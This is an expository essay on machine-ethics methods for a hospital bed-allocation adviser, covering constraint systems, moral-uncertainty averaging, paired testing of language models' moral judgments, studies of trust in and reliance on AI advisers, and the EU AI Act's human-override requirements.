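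Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, propose two tests that an action must pass before its utility counts. An action passes the first if people could still act on their reasons for it when everyone with the same reasons did the same. Suppose a thief takes a watch from a shop because he wants one and can get away with it. The theft fails because if everyone with those reasons stole, the shop would install better security and nobody would get away with it. An action fails the second test if it is incompatible with someone else's ethical plans and that person has not given informed consent. Treating B by force fails this test. Among the options that pass both tests, the right action is whichever one the agent can rationally believe has the highest expected utility.

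The main advantage is that no error in the survival estimates can make the software recommend forcing treatment on B. The doctor and the patients also know this in advance.

Constraints are much harder to apply when an action only risks breaking a rule. Kolker and colleagues report that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued that banning every action with any chance of breaking a rule would be too restrictive. Builders often set a threshold instead, such as the drone's 75% chance of avoiding the playground, but somebody has to choose the number. If the threshold changes with the expected benefit, the constraint becomes more like a utilitarian calculation.

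Kim and colleagues have the opposite problem. In one of their examples, a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows close behind. Braking might cause a collision, and not braking is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian. They conclude that the driver must brake, because it is possible, even if improbable, that the people behind will be unharmed. If the car behind held five people and braking had a 90% chance of killing them all, their test would still require the driver to brake, because it excludes only certain harm and so treats a 90% risk like a 1% risk. Braking would then result in 4.5 expected deaths, compared with at most one from not braking.

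Constraints can also rule out every option. Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, raise this problem about an earlier system that maximises reward subject to a moral principle. Suppose a hospital's software must never move a patient who is benefiting from a bed and never leave a dying patient without one. If B is in the only bed when A arrives, the software can't recommend anything. The builder has to decide beforehand which constraint to relax when they conflict.

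### Values that swamp ordinary quantities

Some limits seem to hold unless the stakes are enormous. Psychologists call a value protected, or sacred, if people refuse to trade it for other things. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) describes MoralDM, a program built to imitate how people decide when such values are involved.

One of their cases comes from an earlier psychology experiment. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. A utilitarian would redirect the convoy, but participants tended not to.

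If no protected value is involved, MoralDM picks the option with the highest utility. If there is one, such as not causing deaths, it picks the option that doesn't violate the value, which usually means doing nothing. But if the utilities differ by an order of magnitude, it goes back to picking the highest. To decide whether two utilities X and Y are close, it uses a number k between 0 and 1:

X and Y are close if |X − Y| ≤ k × (the larger of |X| and |Y|)

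A protected value raises k, so bigger differences between scores count as close. In the convoy case, Dehghani and colleagues score redirecting at 900 and doing nothing at −900. They report that raising k to 1 makes the two close, so the convoy keeps going to the first camp. But a system using the formula as printed would redirect the convoy, because the scores differ by 1,800 and the limit with k at 1 is only 900.

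MoralDM made the same choices as the experiments' participants in all eight scenarios of one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In all eight, people chose the option with lower utility, so a purely utilitarian program would have matched none of their choices. In three of the 11, MoralDM had no rule that applied and relied on comparison with scenarios it had already solved. In one scenario, for example, it had no rule stating that Israelis might regard land as sacred. To cover every such value, a builder would have to list them culture by culture.

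These scores measure how closely the program's judgments match people's. Kim and colleagues warn against inferring what is right from what people happen to value. In the convoy case, for example, a thousand people die if the program gives the answer that matches people's judgments. The design still avoids the worst results of a hard constraint, because a large enough disaster overrides the protected value. Below that point, it favours whatever is already happening. If A had the bed on Monday when B arrived, moving A would probably count as causing a death, so A would keep the bed even though B stood to gain twice as much.

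### Learning how to weigh duties

In 1930, the philosopher W. D. Ross wrote that people have several duties, any of which can give way to a stronger one. His list included keeping promises, making amends, doing good and avoiding harm, but he gave no method for settling conflicts beyond intuition. Anderson and colleagues wanted a program to learn such a method from cases. MedEthEx, the successor to JEREMY, deals only with cases where a competent adult refuses treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

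Somebody scores each of the two actions on three duties: avoiding harm, doing good, and respecting the patient's autonomy. Scores run from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). This allows 18 possible cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four. Each figure below is the score for trying again minus the score for accepting.

| Treatment and reason for refusing it | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Autonomy | Right answer |
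|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a probably fatal infection; long-standing religious belief | +4 | +4 | −3 | Accept |
| Medicine that can only ease some symptoms of a virus; false rumours about safety | 0 | +2 | −2 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy that would give a few more months; patient has convinced himself he has no cancer | +2 | +2 | −2 | Try again |
| Safe surgery to remove a large facial growth; patient seems depressed and resigned to being an outcast | 0 | +4 | −2 | Try again |

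The program then searched for rules that gave the right answer in all four cases. It found a principle that also covers the other 14. Under this principle, the doctor should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some avoidable harm or lose a major benefit.

Anderson and colleagues argue that giving each duty a fixed weight would be too crude, and their cases confirm this. Let the weights be h for avoiding harm, g for doing good and r for respecting autonomy. The chemotherapy case requires 2h + 2g to be more than 2r, so h + g must be greater than r. The antibiotic case requires 4h + 4g to be less than 3r, so h + g must be less than 0.75r. If r is positive, no weights can satisfy both. But this result depends on the scale. If a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, a weighted sum could fit all four cases, so the result doesn't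 rule out adding up duties in general.

If B's refusal is fully autonomous, MedEthEx recommends accepting it, however many life-years B would lose. If B is confused by fever, the program recommends trying again. Both answers seem right, and a doctor can follow the reasoning. But the doctor has to tell it whether the refusal is autonomous, which is often the hardest part of the decision.

The program also can't choose between A and B. It considers one patient and two actions, and Anderson and colleagues left justice, the duty most relevant to sharing out beds, for later work. They chose medicine partly because ethicists agree more there than elsewhere, and they accept that the program can learn only where experts agree. Kim and colleagues, criticising a later program built on the same approach, argue that professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. They add that checking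 whether the experts are right requires principles that don't come from them. This is a fair objection to calling the learned principle correct, but a hospital might still prefer that principle to each doctor's unaided judgment.

### Averaging over moral theories

A builder who doesn't know which moral theory is true could include several. Moral credence is the degree of confidence, from 0 to 1, given to a moral theory, and the credences add up to 1. If each theory gives every option a score, the expected choiceworthiness of an option is the average of its scores, weighted by the credences:

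EC = c₁ × s₁ + c₂ × s₂ + …

Here c₁ is the credence in the first theory, s₁ is the score that theory gives the option, and so on. This is the expected utility formula, with theories in place of outcomes.

In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reject simply following the theory with the highest credence, because this ignores how much is at stake. Their character Susan has medicine that she could give to a human, give to a chimpanzee or divide between them. She knows that dividing it is slightly wrong, but she thinks each of the other options has an even chance of being right or deeply wrong. Dividing it is the sensible choice, for the same reason that Jill should prescribe the second-best drug.

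We can apply the method to the bed on Tuesday, when B is already in it. Suppose moving B would do no medical harm, so that giving the bed to A would gain 0.6 life-years. Suppose also that we have 0.75 credence in utilitarianism and 0.25 in a theory on which B has acquired a claim to the bed. If breaking that claim is as bad as losing w life-years, B should stay when 0.25 × w is more than 0.75 × 0.6, that is, when w is above 1.8.

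The result is a compromise in which B's claim counts but isn't absolute. However, w can't be found in any hospital record. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this kind of averaging only when differences between scores are meaningful within each theory and a unit means the same in all of them. They think other methods are appropriate when theories only rank the options, or when their units can't be compared. Many theories of duty only classify acts as permitted or forbidden, so a builder who gives them numbers may be inventing most of the result.

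Large scores cause another problem, known as fanaticism. If the software assigns a credence of 0.001 to a theory under which moving B scores −10,000, that theory alone lowers the average for moving B by 10, far more than the 0.6 life-years at issue. Ecoffet and Lehman propose giving each theory a limited voting budget. Kolker and colleagues (2025) rank the theories instead. Ranking avoids converting scores into a common unit, but a minor consideration under a higher-ranked theory can then outweigh a major one under a lower-ranked theory.

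### A robot in a burning hospital

Credences usually stay the same from case to case. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that they should change with the circumstances, because some theories are harder to apply well in some situations. Its example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. The robot has time for only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin that could treat dozens of patients, and the other contains an unconscious patient who will die unless the robot puts out the fire there.

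The robot predicts that the blockade will last, so utilitarianism favours the insulin, and left scores 1 and right scores 0. The other theory, deontology, judges actions by duties and prohibitions instead of by consequences alone. The robot's one deontological rule is to fight fires where someone is in immediate danger, so under deontology left scores 0 and right scores 3. The initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology.

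The prediction about the blockade is unreliable because the robot has little time and computing power. A fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. Szabo and Modgil represent this unreliability by giving each theory's judgment of each room a factor between 0 and 1. Utilitarianism's judgment of the left room gets 0.1, and all the others get 1. Szabo and Modgil then offer two ways to adjust the credences.

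Product rule: new credence = α × (all the factors multiplied together) × old credence

Minimum rule: new credence = α × (the smallest of the factors and the old credence)

α scales the new credences for a room so that they add up to 1. For the left room, the product rule gives 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for utilitarianism and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 for deontology. Dividing each by their sum of 0.46 gives about 0.13 and 0.87. The minimum rule gives 0.1 and 0.4 before scaling and 0.2 and 0.8 after. The credences for the right room stay at 0.6 and 0.4.

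| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted credences | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Product rule | 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 0 = 0.13 | 1.2 |
| Minimum rule | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 | 1.2 |

The robot goes right and saves the patient under either rule. It would also have gone right without any adjustment, so this example doesn't show the adjustment making a difference. If deontology had scored the right room at 1 instead of 3, that room's average would be 0.4. The robot would then go left with the unadjusted credences and right with the adjusted ones.

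The two rules can give different results when several factors apply. Szabo and Modgil also want to allow for uncertainty about distant consequences, which they call closely related to limited computing power. If utilitarianism got 0.1 for each factor, the product rule would cut its credence for the left room to about 0.015, while the minimum rule would leave it at 0.2. Multiplying related factors risks counting the same weakness twice, as with the laboratory result repeated in a nurse's note.

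A deeper objection is that a poor forecast is no reason to doubt utilitarianism, because it doesn't make well-being matter less. A utilitarian would change the probability that the blockade will last, and that might not change the choice. Suppose 30 people will die without the insulin if the blockade lasts, and none if it ends. Saving the insulin then saves more lives in expectation as long as the blockade has more than a 1 in 30 chance of lasting. Lowering the credence in utilitarianism hides this calculation, though it may still be a useful rough correction for a robot that can't estimate the probability.

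### When every theory prefers the other room

Szabo and Modgil's next example, which replaces deontology with Hare's two-level utilitarianism, has a stranger result. Under a rule about saving lives, the right room scores 3. No rule covers insulin, so the left room's score is calculated instead, and it comes to 4. Under act utilitarianism, the left room still scores 1 and the right room 0. The left room therefore scores one point higher under both theories.

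The robot now has so little computing power that all its calculations are unreliable and get a factor of 0.1. Only two-level utilitarianism's judgment of the right room keeps a factor of 1, because it comes from a rule. Starting again from 0.6 and 0.4, the product rule gives these results:

| | Left: credence | Left: score | Right: credence | Right: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
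| Two-level utilitarianism | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The robot goes right, although both theories prefer left. This violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the overall ranking to put one option above another if every theory does. If the credences were the same for both rooms, left would always be ahead by one point. Right comes out ahead here because two-level utilitarianism gives both rooms higher scores than the other theory does, and it has much more influence on the right room's average than on the left room's. Szabo and Modgil prove that averaging can violate the principle in this way with either of their adjustment rules.

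They compare the result with Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. In their account of admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted a higher proportion of women than of men, yet men had the higher rate overall because more women had applied to the hardest departments to get into. In the robot's case, the theories correspond to departments and the scores to admission rates. The right room is like the men, because most of its weight falls on the generous theory.

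Szabo and Modgil conclude that the violation is not really a problem, and that it shows the limits of methods that ignore context. The comparison with Berkeley explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice. To find out whether Berkeley's departments favoured men, someone would look at the rates within each department. The equivalent for the robot is to compare the rooms under each theory separately, and both theories favour left. MacAskill and colleagues also accept a principle they call Dominance, which implies that the robot should go left.

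When credences vary by room, the result also depends on where each theory's scale starts. If we subtract 3 from all of two-level utilitarianism's scores, they become 1 for left and 0 for right, the averages become 1.0 and 0, and the robot goes left. With fixed credences, the same subtraction would not change the choice, because only the differences between scores matter.

The deontology example has the same weakness. Subtracting 3 from utilitarianism's scores gives −2 for left and −3 for right, as if the builder had counted losses instead of gains. Under the minimum rule, the left room then averages −0.4 and the right room −0.6, so the robot saves the insulin instead of the patient. The product rule leads to the same choice.

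This seems a serious fault in the method unless the theories share a meaningful zero. Szabo and Modgil don't discuss how to assign the scores. A builder could avoid this fault by using the same credences for every option in a comparison and accounting for poor forecasts in the probabilities. At the least, the software should not recommend an option if every theory it uses ranks the same alternative higher.

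### Judging a choice from its possible outcomes

In hypothetical retrospection, a procedure Hansson devised, the decision-maker imagines each way a choice could turn out and asks whether the choice would still be defensible afterwards, given what was known at the time. This procedure needs no exchange rate between theories. Suppose you can have an apple, or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. If you toss and lose, you can still defend the choice, because you had a good chance of something much better. If you take the apple, you have to admit that you passed up that chance, so you should toss the coin.

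Hansson objected to expected utility because it requires a single number for every outcome. A holiday is clearly better than an apple, but it is hard to say by how much, and 1,001 apples may be no more tempting than 1,000. Kolker and colleagues (2025) add that if an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as one death, which few people believe.

Kolker and colleagues' program compares the possible outcomes of different actions in pairs. It counts an outcome as indefensible if it breaks a moral principle that the other outcome doesn't, and if the action that led to it was also more likely to break that principle. For utilitarianism, this means the outcome was worse and the action had lower expected utility. The program then picks the action with the lowest total probability of an indefensible outcome.

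If utilitarianism is the only theory and every outcome has a single score, this procedure gives the same recommendation as maximizing expected utility, because the action with the highest expected utility can always be defended. It can give a different recommendation when there are several theories, or when values are too different to put on one scale.

Kolker and colleagues tested it on a university library system that could help a student revise for an exam the next morning. The system can use other students' borrowing records to work out which book would be useful. The student has a 54% chance of passing with the recommendation and a 30% chance without it. If passing is all that matters, the program recommends the book. If there is also a rule against misusing personal data, every outcome of recommending the book becomes indefensible, because the misuse is certain. Saying nothing is indefensible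 only if the student fails, which has a 70% chance of happening, so the program says nothing.

Many people would agree with this, but the program would give the same answer if the book gave a patient a 54% chance of survival instead of 30%, because the probabilities are the same and the procedure doesn't consider how much worse it is to die than to fail an exam. In a case like this, the data rule works as a hard constraint.

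In the firefighting robot example, hypothetical retrospection gets the puzzling case right. Utilitarianism and deontology both favor the left room, so only going left is defensible. When the two theories disagree, though, one supports each room and the other opposes it, so the result is a tie.

The 2025 paper breaks such ties by ranking the theories, and extends the procedure to sequences of actions. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery. If he steals some, there is a 60% chance that both of them live, a 15% chance that only he dies, a 15% chance that only she dies, and a 10% chance that both die. With each death scored at −10, stealing at once has an expected utility of −5, compared with −8.4 for waiting two hours. A utilitarian would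 therefore tell him to steal now. Under a theory that forbids theft, he should wait, so the system's recommendation depends on which theory its builder ranks higher.

The procedure also handles very small chances badly when it treats some goods as immeasurably more important than others. Kolker and colleagues admit that following it would mean giving up a free apple every day for a tiny chance of the holiday. They conclude that expected utility still has a role.

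## Testing the advice and the people who use it

A program can apply its builder's chosen theory correctly and still give bad advice because somebody entered an old test result or a vivid sentence in the notes influenced the recommendation. Running a case twice with one thing changed is the most direct way to find such faults. A change that affects somebody's well-being should be able to alter the recommendation, and any other change should leave it the same.

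### Three pairs for the bed case

These pairs start from Monday's illustrative figures, when B would gain 6.0 life-years from the bed and A 3.0.

| What changes | First version | Second version | Correct recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical fact | B's chance with the bed is 0.6 | B's chance with the bed is 0.3 | B, then A |
| Names and order | A's record comes first | B's record comes first, and the patients have swapped names | The patient who would gain 6.0 life-years, both times |
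| Emotional colour | The notes say that both patients are equally frightened | The notes add a description of A's shaking hands and pleas for help | B, both times |

The medical pair needs another case in which B's chance falls only to 0.4, too small a drop to move the bed to A. A program that switches to A after any bad news about B would pass at 0.3 but fail at 0.4.

In the emotional pair, the extra description has to be about A, the patient who should not get the bed. If it were about B, a program swayed by emotional language would still recommend B, and the tester would miss the fault. The description also mustn't add anything an act utilitarian would have to count, such as the distress of A's daughter weeping in the corridor. A harder version uses Tuesday's figures, where A leads by only 0.6 life-years, and describes B's fear instead.

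A program should pass a pair only if both recommendations are correct. By this standard, a program that chose by coin toss would pass about 25% of pairs. If the tester checked only that the answer stayed the same in the emotional pair, that program would pass half the time, and one that always recommended A would pass every time.

### Keeping the question the same

A test has to keep the question the same as well as the facts. In *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, Sheskin and Baumard (2016) asked people in the United States about diverting a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When asked whether this was morally acceptable, 70% said yes, but only 36% did when asked whether it was morally required. Each study had only 100 participants, divided between two versions, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error.

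When the side track was empty, 92% of people said that diverting the trolley was required, so they weren't simply reluctant to call anything required. When there was one person on each track, only 28% thought diverting it was acceptable.

For an act utilitarian, by contrast, if one option is best, it is both acceptable and required, so on Monday's figures an act utilitarian would answer yes to both questions about giving B the bed. If the patients tie, giving the bed to either is acceptable and neither choice is required. A tester can use these questions to check whether a program described as utilitarian is, but shouldn't switch between them within a pair.

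Asking people what they would do is different from asking them what is appropriate. Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, gave 334 French psychology students three dilemmas about killing one person to save five. Some students read a short story before the questions, and others got only the questions. The story made no difference to how appropriate they thought the killing was, but it made them more likely to say they would do it.

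This effect comes partly from the information in the stories, not just their wording. For example, the footbridge story, unlike the bare question, stated that pushing a stranger off the bridge was the only way to save the five workmen. That gives a utilitarian good reason to be more willing to push him.

### Language models as advisers

Some people take moral questions to a general-purpose language model, a program that learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Nobody has written a formula for its moral advice, so testing that advice matters even more than testing the hospital's calculation.

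A language model can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Suppose it recommends B in 90% of runs of one version and 80% of runs of the other. With 60 runs of each, the typical random error in the difference is about 6.5 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 400 runs of each, the error is 2.5 points and the gap is almost certainly real.

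In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on Contextual MoralChoice, a set of paired dilemmas. They started with 680 existing dilemmas and kept those in which exactly one of two actions breaks a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law". They then used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma, and reviewed the results by hand. The final set has 302 base dilemmas. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader.

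| Variation | Change to the hostage dilemma | Number of dilemmas with this variation | Average shift among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated consequences | Killing the leader could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes | 269 | 0.083 |
| Emotion | The hostages scream and plead for help on a recording | 138 | 0.105 |
| Relationship | The hostages are your family | 178 | 0.122 |

The models answered each version 60 times, ten for each combination of three ways of asking the question and two orders for the actions. The shift is the probability of choosing the rule-breaking action in the variation minus the probability in the base version. If a model chooses to kill the leader in 20% of its answers to the base version and 30% of its answers to the variation, the shift is 0.10.

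In the base versions, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The variations made nearly all of them more likely to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that kept strictly to the rule in the base versions shifted about as much as the others, so a tester could not have predicted the shift from their base answers alone.

Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. Relationships shifted people's answers most and stated consequences shifted them least, while the models' average shifts were in the opposite order. Some models were exceptions, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which responded more strongly to emotion and relationships.

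Models that agreed with people on the base dilemmas did not necessarily shift their judgments when people did. OpenHermes 2.5 agreed with people on only 35% of base dilemmas, yet its shifts matched people's better than those of many models that agreed more often. For emotional variations, its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which agreed with people on 50% of base dilemmas. The comparison is rough because, with 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be chance, and because most respondents were young Europeans.

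Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that the experiment also had no variations that added a morally irrelevant detail. It is therefore hard to know how much of a shift comes from the moral content and how much from the extra text. The relationship variations, which shifted the models least, were also the only ones that added hardly any words. In the bed case, a tester could check the effect of extra text by adding a sentence about the year the hospital was built. Every variation was also meant to make breaking the rule more attractive, so a model that drifted towards rule-breaking whenever the text changed would look sensitive to context.

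Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2025 study by Oh and Demberg in which trivial formatting changes altered language models' moral judgments. To keep such effects out of their own results, Sauter and Schirmer averaged over different question forms and action orders. A hospital doesn't have that protection if a doctor asks once, in one form, and acts on the answer.

Sauter and Schirmer collected the answers in November 2025 from these models:

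| Developer or model family | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B |
| Mistral and models based on it | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, OpenHermes 2.5, Zephyr 7B |
| Alibaba | Qwen1.5 7B, Qwen2 7B, Qwen3 4B and 8B |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek LLM 7B, V3 and V3.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

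The list contains no Google models and no models from 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The researchers turned off extended reasoning in the newer models, but turning it on in a separate check made little difference.

### Which shifts a utilitarian could defend

The variations kept the available actions, the number of people and the main outcome the same, so an ideal utilitarian who understood the base version should have given the same answer in most cases.

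Stated consequences are the most likely exception. Preventing further crimes is a new benefit of killing the gang's leader, so it gives a utilitarian more reason to kill him, but preventing the hostages' deaths isn't new, because killing him is already the only way to save them in the base version. If a model's judgment shifts because someone has spelled out a benefit that was already present, the fault is in its first answer, which didn't account for that benefit.

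Emotional details can also carry information. Screams may be evidence that the hostages are suffering more than the reader had assumed. That suffering counts, but it should rarely decide the matter when the hostages' lives are at stake. In the bed case, A's fear can't justify a change, because B is equally frightened, as already stated in the notes.

The shift in judgment when relatives are involved is the hardest to defend, since an impartial utilitarian gives your family's lives the same weight as strangers' lives. Your grief would count, but strangers have families who would grieve too. Some utilitarians argue that people should generally look after their own relatives, because they know them best and the arrangement works well for everybody. That may justify feeding your own children first, but it is a much weaker reason for killing someone to save your family when you wouldn't do it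 to save another family.

This was also the largest shift among the people surveyed. Tuning a model to respond to context as people do would therefore make it worse at giving impartial advice. A model that becomes more willing to break a rule isn't always closer to choosing the best outcome, so the size of its shifts doesn't measure how utilitarian it is.

Builders may be able to adjust these responses directly. Sauter and Schirmer tried this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. They recorded the numbers the model computes internally for a dilemma with and without a variation, and subtracted one set from the other. They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the variation moved the model further towards breaking the rule. When the model answered new dilemmas, subtracting a multiple of this average from its internal numbers made it less sensitive to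 the variation, and adding a multiple made it more sensitive.

At the strongest setting, the effect reversed on average, so details that had pushed the model towards breaking the rule now pushed it away from doing so. The adjustment also lowered scores on general tests by 1 to 3 percentage points. A utilitarian builder might want to reduce a model's response to relationships, but reducing its response to stated consequences would make it less sensitive to the information that utilitarian advice depends on.

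### When the facts really change

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 12 scenarios from earlier studies of Iranian bilinguals. Some scenarios test whether a model's judgment changes when the consequences do. In one, a hospital director can take his son off a ventilator, killing him, to save five COVID-19 patients. Both models approved, as did 55.5% of the people. In another version, removing the son would not save the five, and both models refused, which is the right pattern for a utilitarian. However, the paper describes this second version inconsistently, as its methods section says the patients would survive with painful lung inflammation.

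In another pair of scenarios, the director can save his son by transferring him to a better-equipped hospital, but this would infect some nurses. ChatGPT approved of the transfer when the nurses would survive and opposed it when they would die. Claude opposed it in both versions, citing public health in the one where the nurses would survive. A utilitarian could defend that answer if the nurses were likely to infect other people, but then the scenario should include that risk. Among the people, 47% approved of the transfer even when it would kill the nurses.

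The models did worse when the method of killing changed but the outcome stayed the same. In a similar scenario, a hospital can save five patients by taking a young man off a ventilator or by sharing his oxygen supply with them. Either method kills him. On a scale from 1 (not at all moral) to 7 (very moral), ChatGPT rated taking him off the ventilator at 2 and sharing the oxygen at 4. Claude rated them at 4 and 5. Most people made a similar distinction, but an act utilitarian would give both methods the same rating unless their effects differed in some other way.

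Barabadi and colleagues also compared the models with later versions. ChatGPT 5 made the same choices as ChatGPT 4 in 82.4% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 70.6%. Some of the differences may be random, because the researchers used the ordinary web interface and seem to have recorded only one answer per question. Even so, a hospital that relies on a company's model should repeat its paired tests after every update. Otherwise B might lose the bed because of a software update, with no change in either patient.

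### Why people distrust utilitarian advisers

Good advice doesn't help if doctors reject it. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments on trust in human and AI advisers, with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the UK read two dilemmas about killing one person to save several. In half the dilemmas, the death was the means of saving the others, as when someone smothers a crying baby so that soldiers won't find a group in hiding. In the other half, the death was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one.

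Each participant saw advice from two human experts or two AI systems. In one dilemma, an adviser recommended the killing because it would bring about better consequences overall. In the other, the second adviser rejected the killing because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. The human and AI advisers used the same wording.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and placed more blame on anyone who followed their advice. They trusted utilitarian advisers, whether human or AI, less than non-utilitarian ones when the death was a means, but more when it was a side effect.

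Part of the explanation is that people trust advisers who agree with them. Before seeing any advice, 70.3% of participants favoured the killing when it was a side effect, and 42.3% when it was a means. But after Myers and Everett accounted for this agreement, participants still trusted non-utilitarian advisers more in both kinds of dilemma. When participants agreed with an adviser, they also thought it was less likely to agree with them next time if it was an AI than if it was a human. In the University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, Everett says that to trust an AI, people need it to be accurate and to use a kind of moral reasoning they feel comfortable with.

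Giving the free bed to B is more like the side-effect dilemmas, since A's death wouldn't help B. Taking B off a ventilator to give it to A may seem more like the other dilemmas, so doctors might accept utilitarian advice about an empty bed but resist it once the bed is occupied. None of the experiments here tested this. If a builder tried to win doctors' trust by having the software present its calculation as a matter of duty, doctors who relied on that explanation would be checking reasons the software hadn't used.

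### Cadets who followed advice and then reversed

People who say they distrust an adviser may follow it anyway. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months working with an adviser in command-and-control exercises. The adviser was a humanoid robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to choose who would die.

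| Option | Approximate total deaths |
|---|---|
| Sacrifice all the soldiers and save all the civilians | 6 million |
| Sacrifice most of the soldiers and save most of the civilians | 6 million |
| Balance the deaths | 5 million |
| Sacrifice most of the civilians and save most of the soldiers | 5 million |
| Sacrifice all the civilians and save all the soldiers | 4 million |

If nothing else differs, an act utilitarian would choose the last option. The cadets made a choice, read advice to minimise total deaths, and chose again. They then read advice from the same adviser to minimise civilian deaths and chose a third time. The casualty figures stayed the same throughout.

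After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice, and 28 of those 30 changed again after the second. The proportion who changed after the first advice was almost the same whether it came from a robot (20 of 41) or a person (10 of 21). But with groups this small, the study could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points.

Of the 30 cadets who changed their choice at first, 16 eventually went back to their original choice. Across the whole group, 19 cadets made a final choice that protected civilians more than their first choice did, and one made a final choice that protected civilians less.

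The cadets had learned nothing new about the war, so these reversals look like the mistake that the emotional pair is meant to detect in software. Each piece of advice may also have drawn attention to a consideration that the cadet had neglected. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Every cadet got the advice in the same order, and no comparison group answered three times without advice. The second recommendation was also closer to what most cadets had originally wanted.

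When participants explained their choices, no more than 8% at either stage said they were simply following the adviser. Several in the robot group were openly hostile, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Yet nearly half of that group had changed their choice after the robot's first advice. A hospital therefore can't find out how much its doctors rely on the software by asking them.

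Tossell and colleagues recommend that systems show competing values at the same time, and that people with the authority to decide review any advice about lethal force. Showing the cases for A and B together seems sensible, because their order is then less likely to determine the choice. Their study didn't test this, though, so a builder would need to try showing the cases both together and one after the other with doctors.

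### Measuring reliance

Over-reliance means following advice that the user had enough information to reject. Rejecting good advice is the opposite mistake and can do as much harm. How often doctors agree with the software doesn't show whether they are making either mistake.

Suppose a hospital gives doctors 100 practice cases, each with two patients and a known right answer. In some, the software uses an outdated figure, such as 0.6 for B when the paper record contains the new result of 0.3. Each doctor chooses alone, sees the recommendation, and then makes a final choice. If each doctor working alone is right in 70 cases, the software is right in 80, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree in 38 cases. The software is right in 24 of these and the doctor in 14.

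| | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the software's choice when the software is right | 20 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Switches to the software's choice when the software is wrong | 4 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Final choices that are right, out of 100 | 86 | 76 |

Both doctors switch 24 times, so counting switches would make them look equally reliant on the software. But the first does better than the software, and the second would have done better by always following it. The hospital should also record the life-years lost through each mistake, not just the number of mistakes.

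Unless doctors record a choice before seeing the software's advice, nobody can tell whether a doctor who agrees with it was persuaded by it or already held the same view. Recording a choice might take too long in an emergency, so this works better in training than at the bedside.

### The right to override

Doctors couldn't override the UK's liver score for the patients it disadvantaged. In the figures above, the software alone would be right in 80 cases, so a right to override it helps if the first doctor uses it and does harm if the second does. Act utilitarianism therefore doesn't always support such a right. The strongest reason to allow overrides is that software tends to repeat the same mistake. If a faulty model underestimates how much every patient with cancer would benefit, doctors who can override it can protect some of those patients before anyone fixes the model.

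EU law will require something similar. The AI Act classifies systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk, and this would probably include the hospital's software if it ranked emergency admissions. Builders must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, and disregard or reverse its recommendations. Hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

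These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the Act's high-risk list, which includes triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

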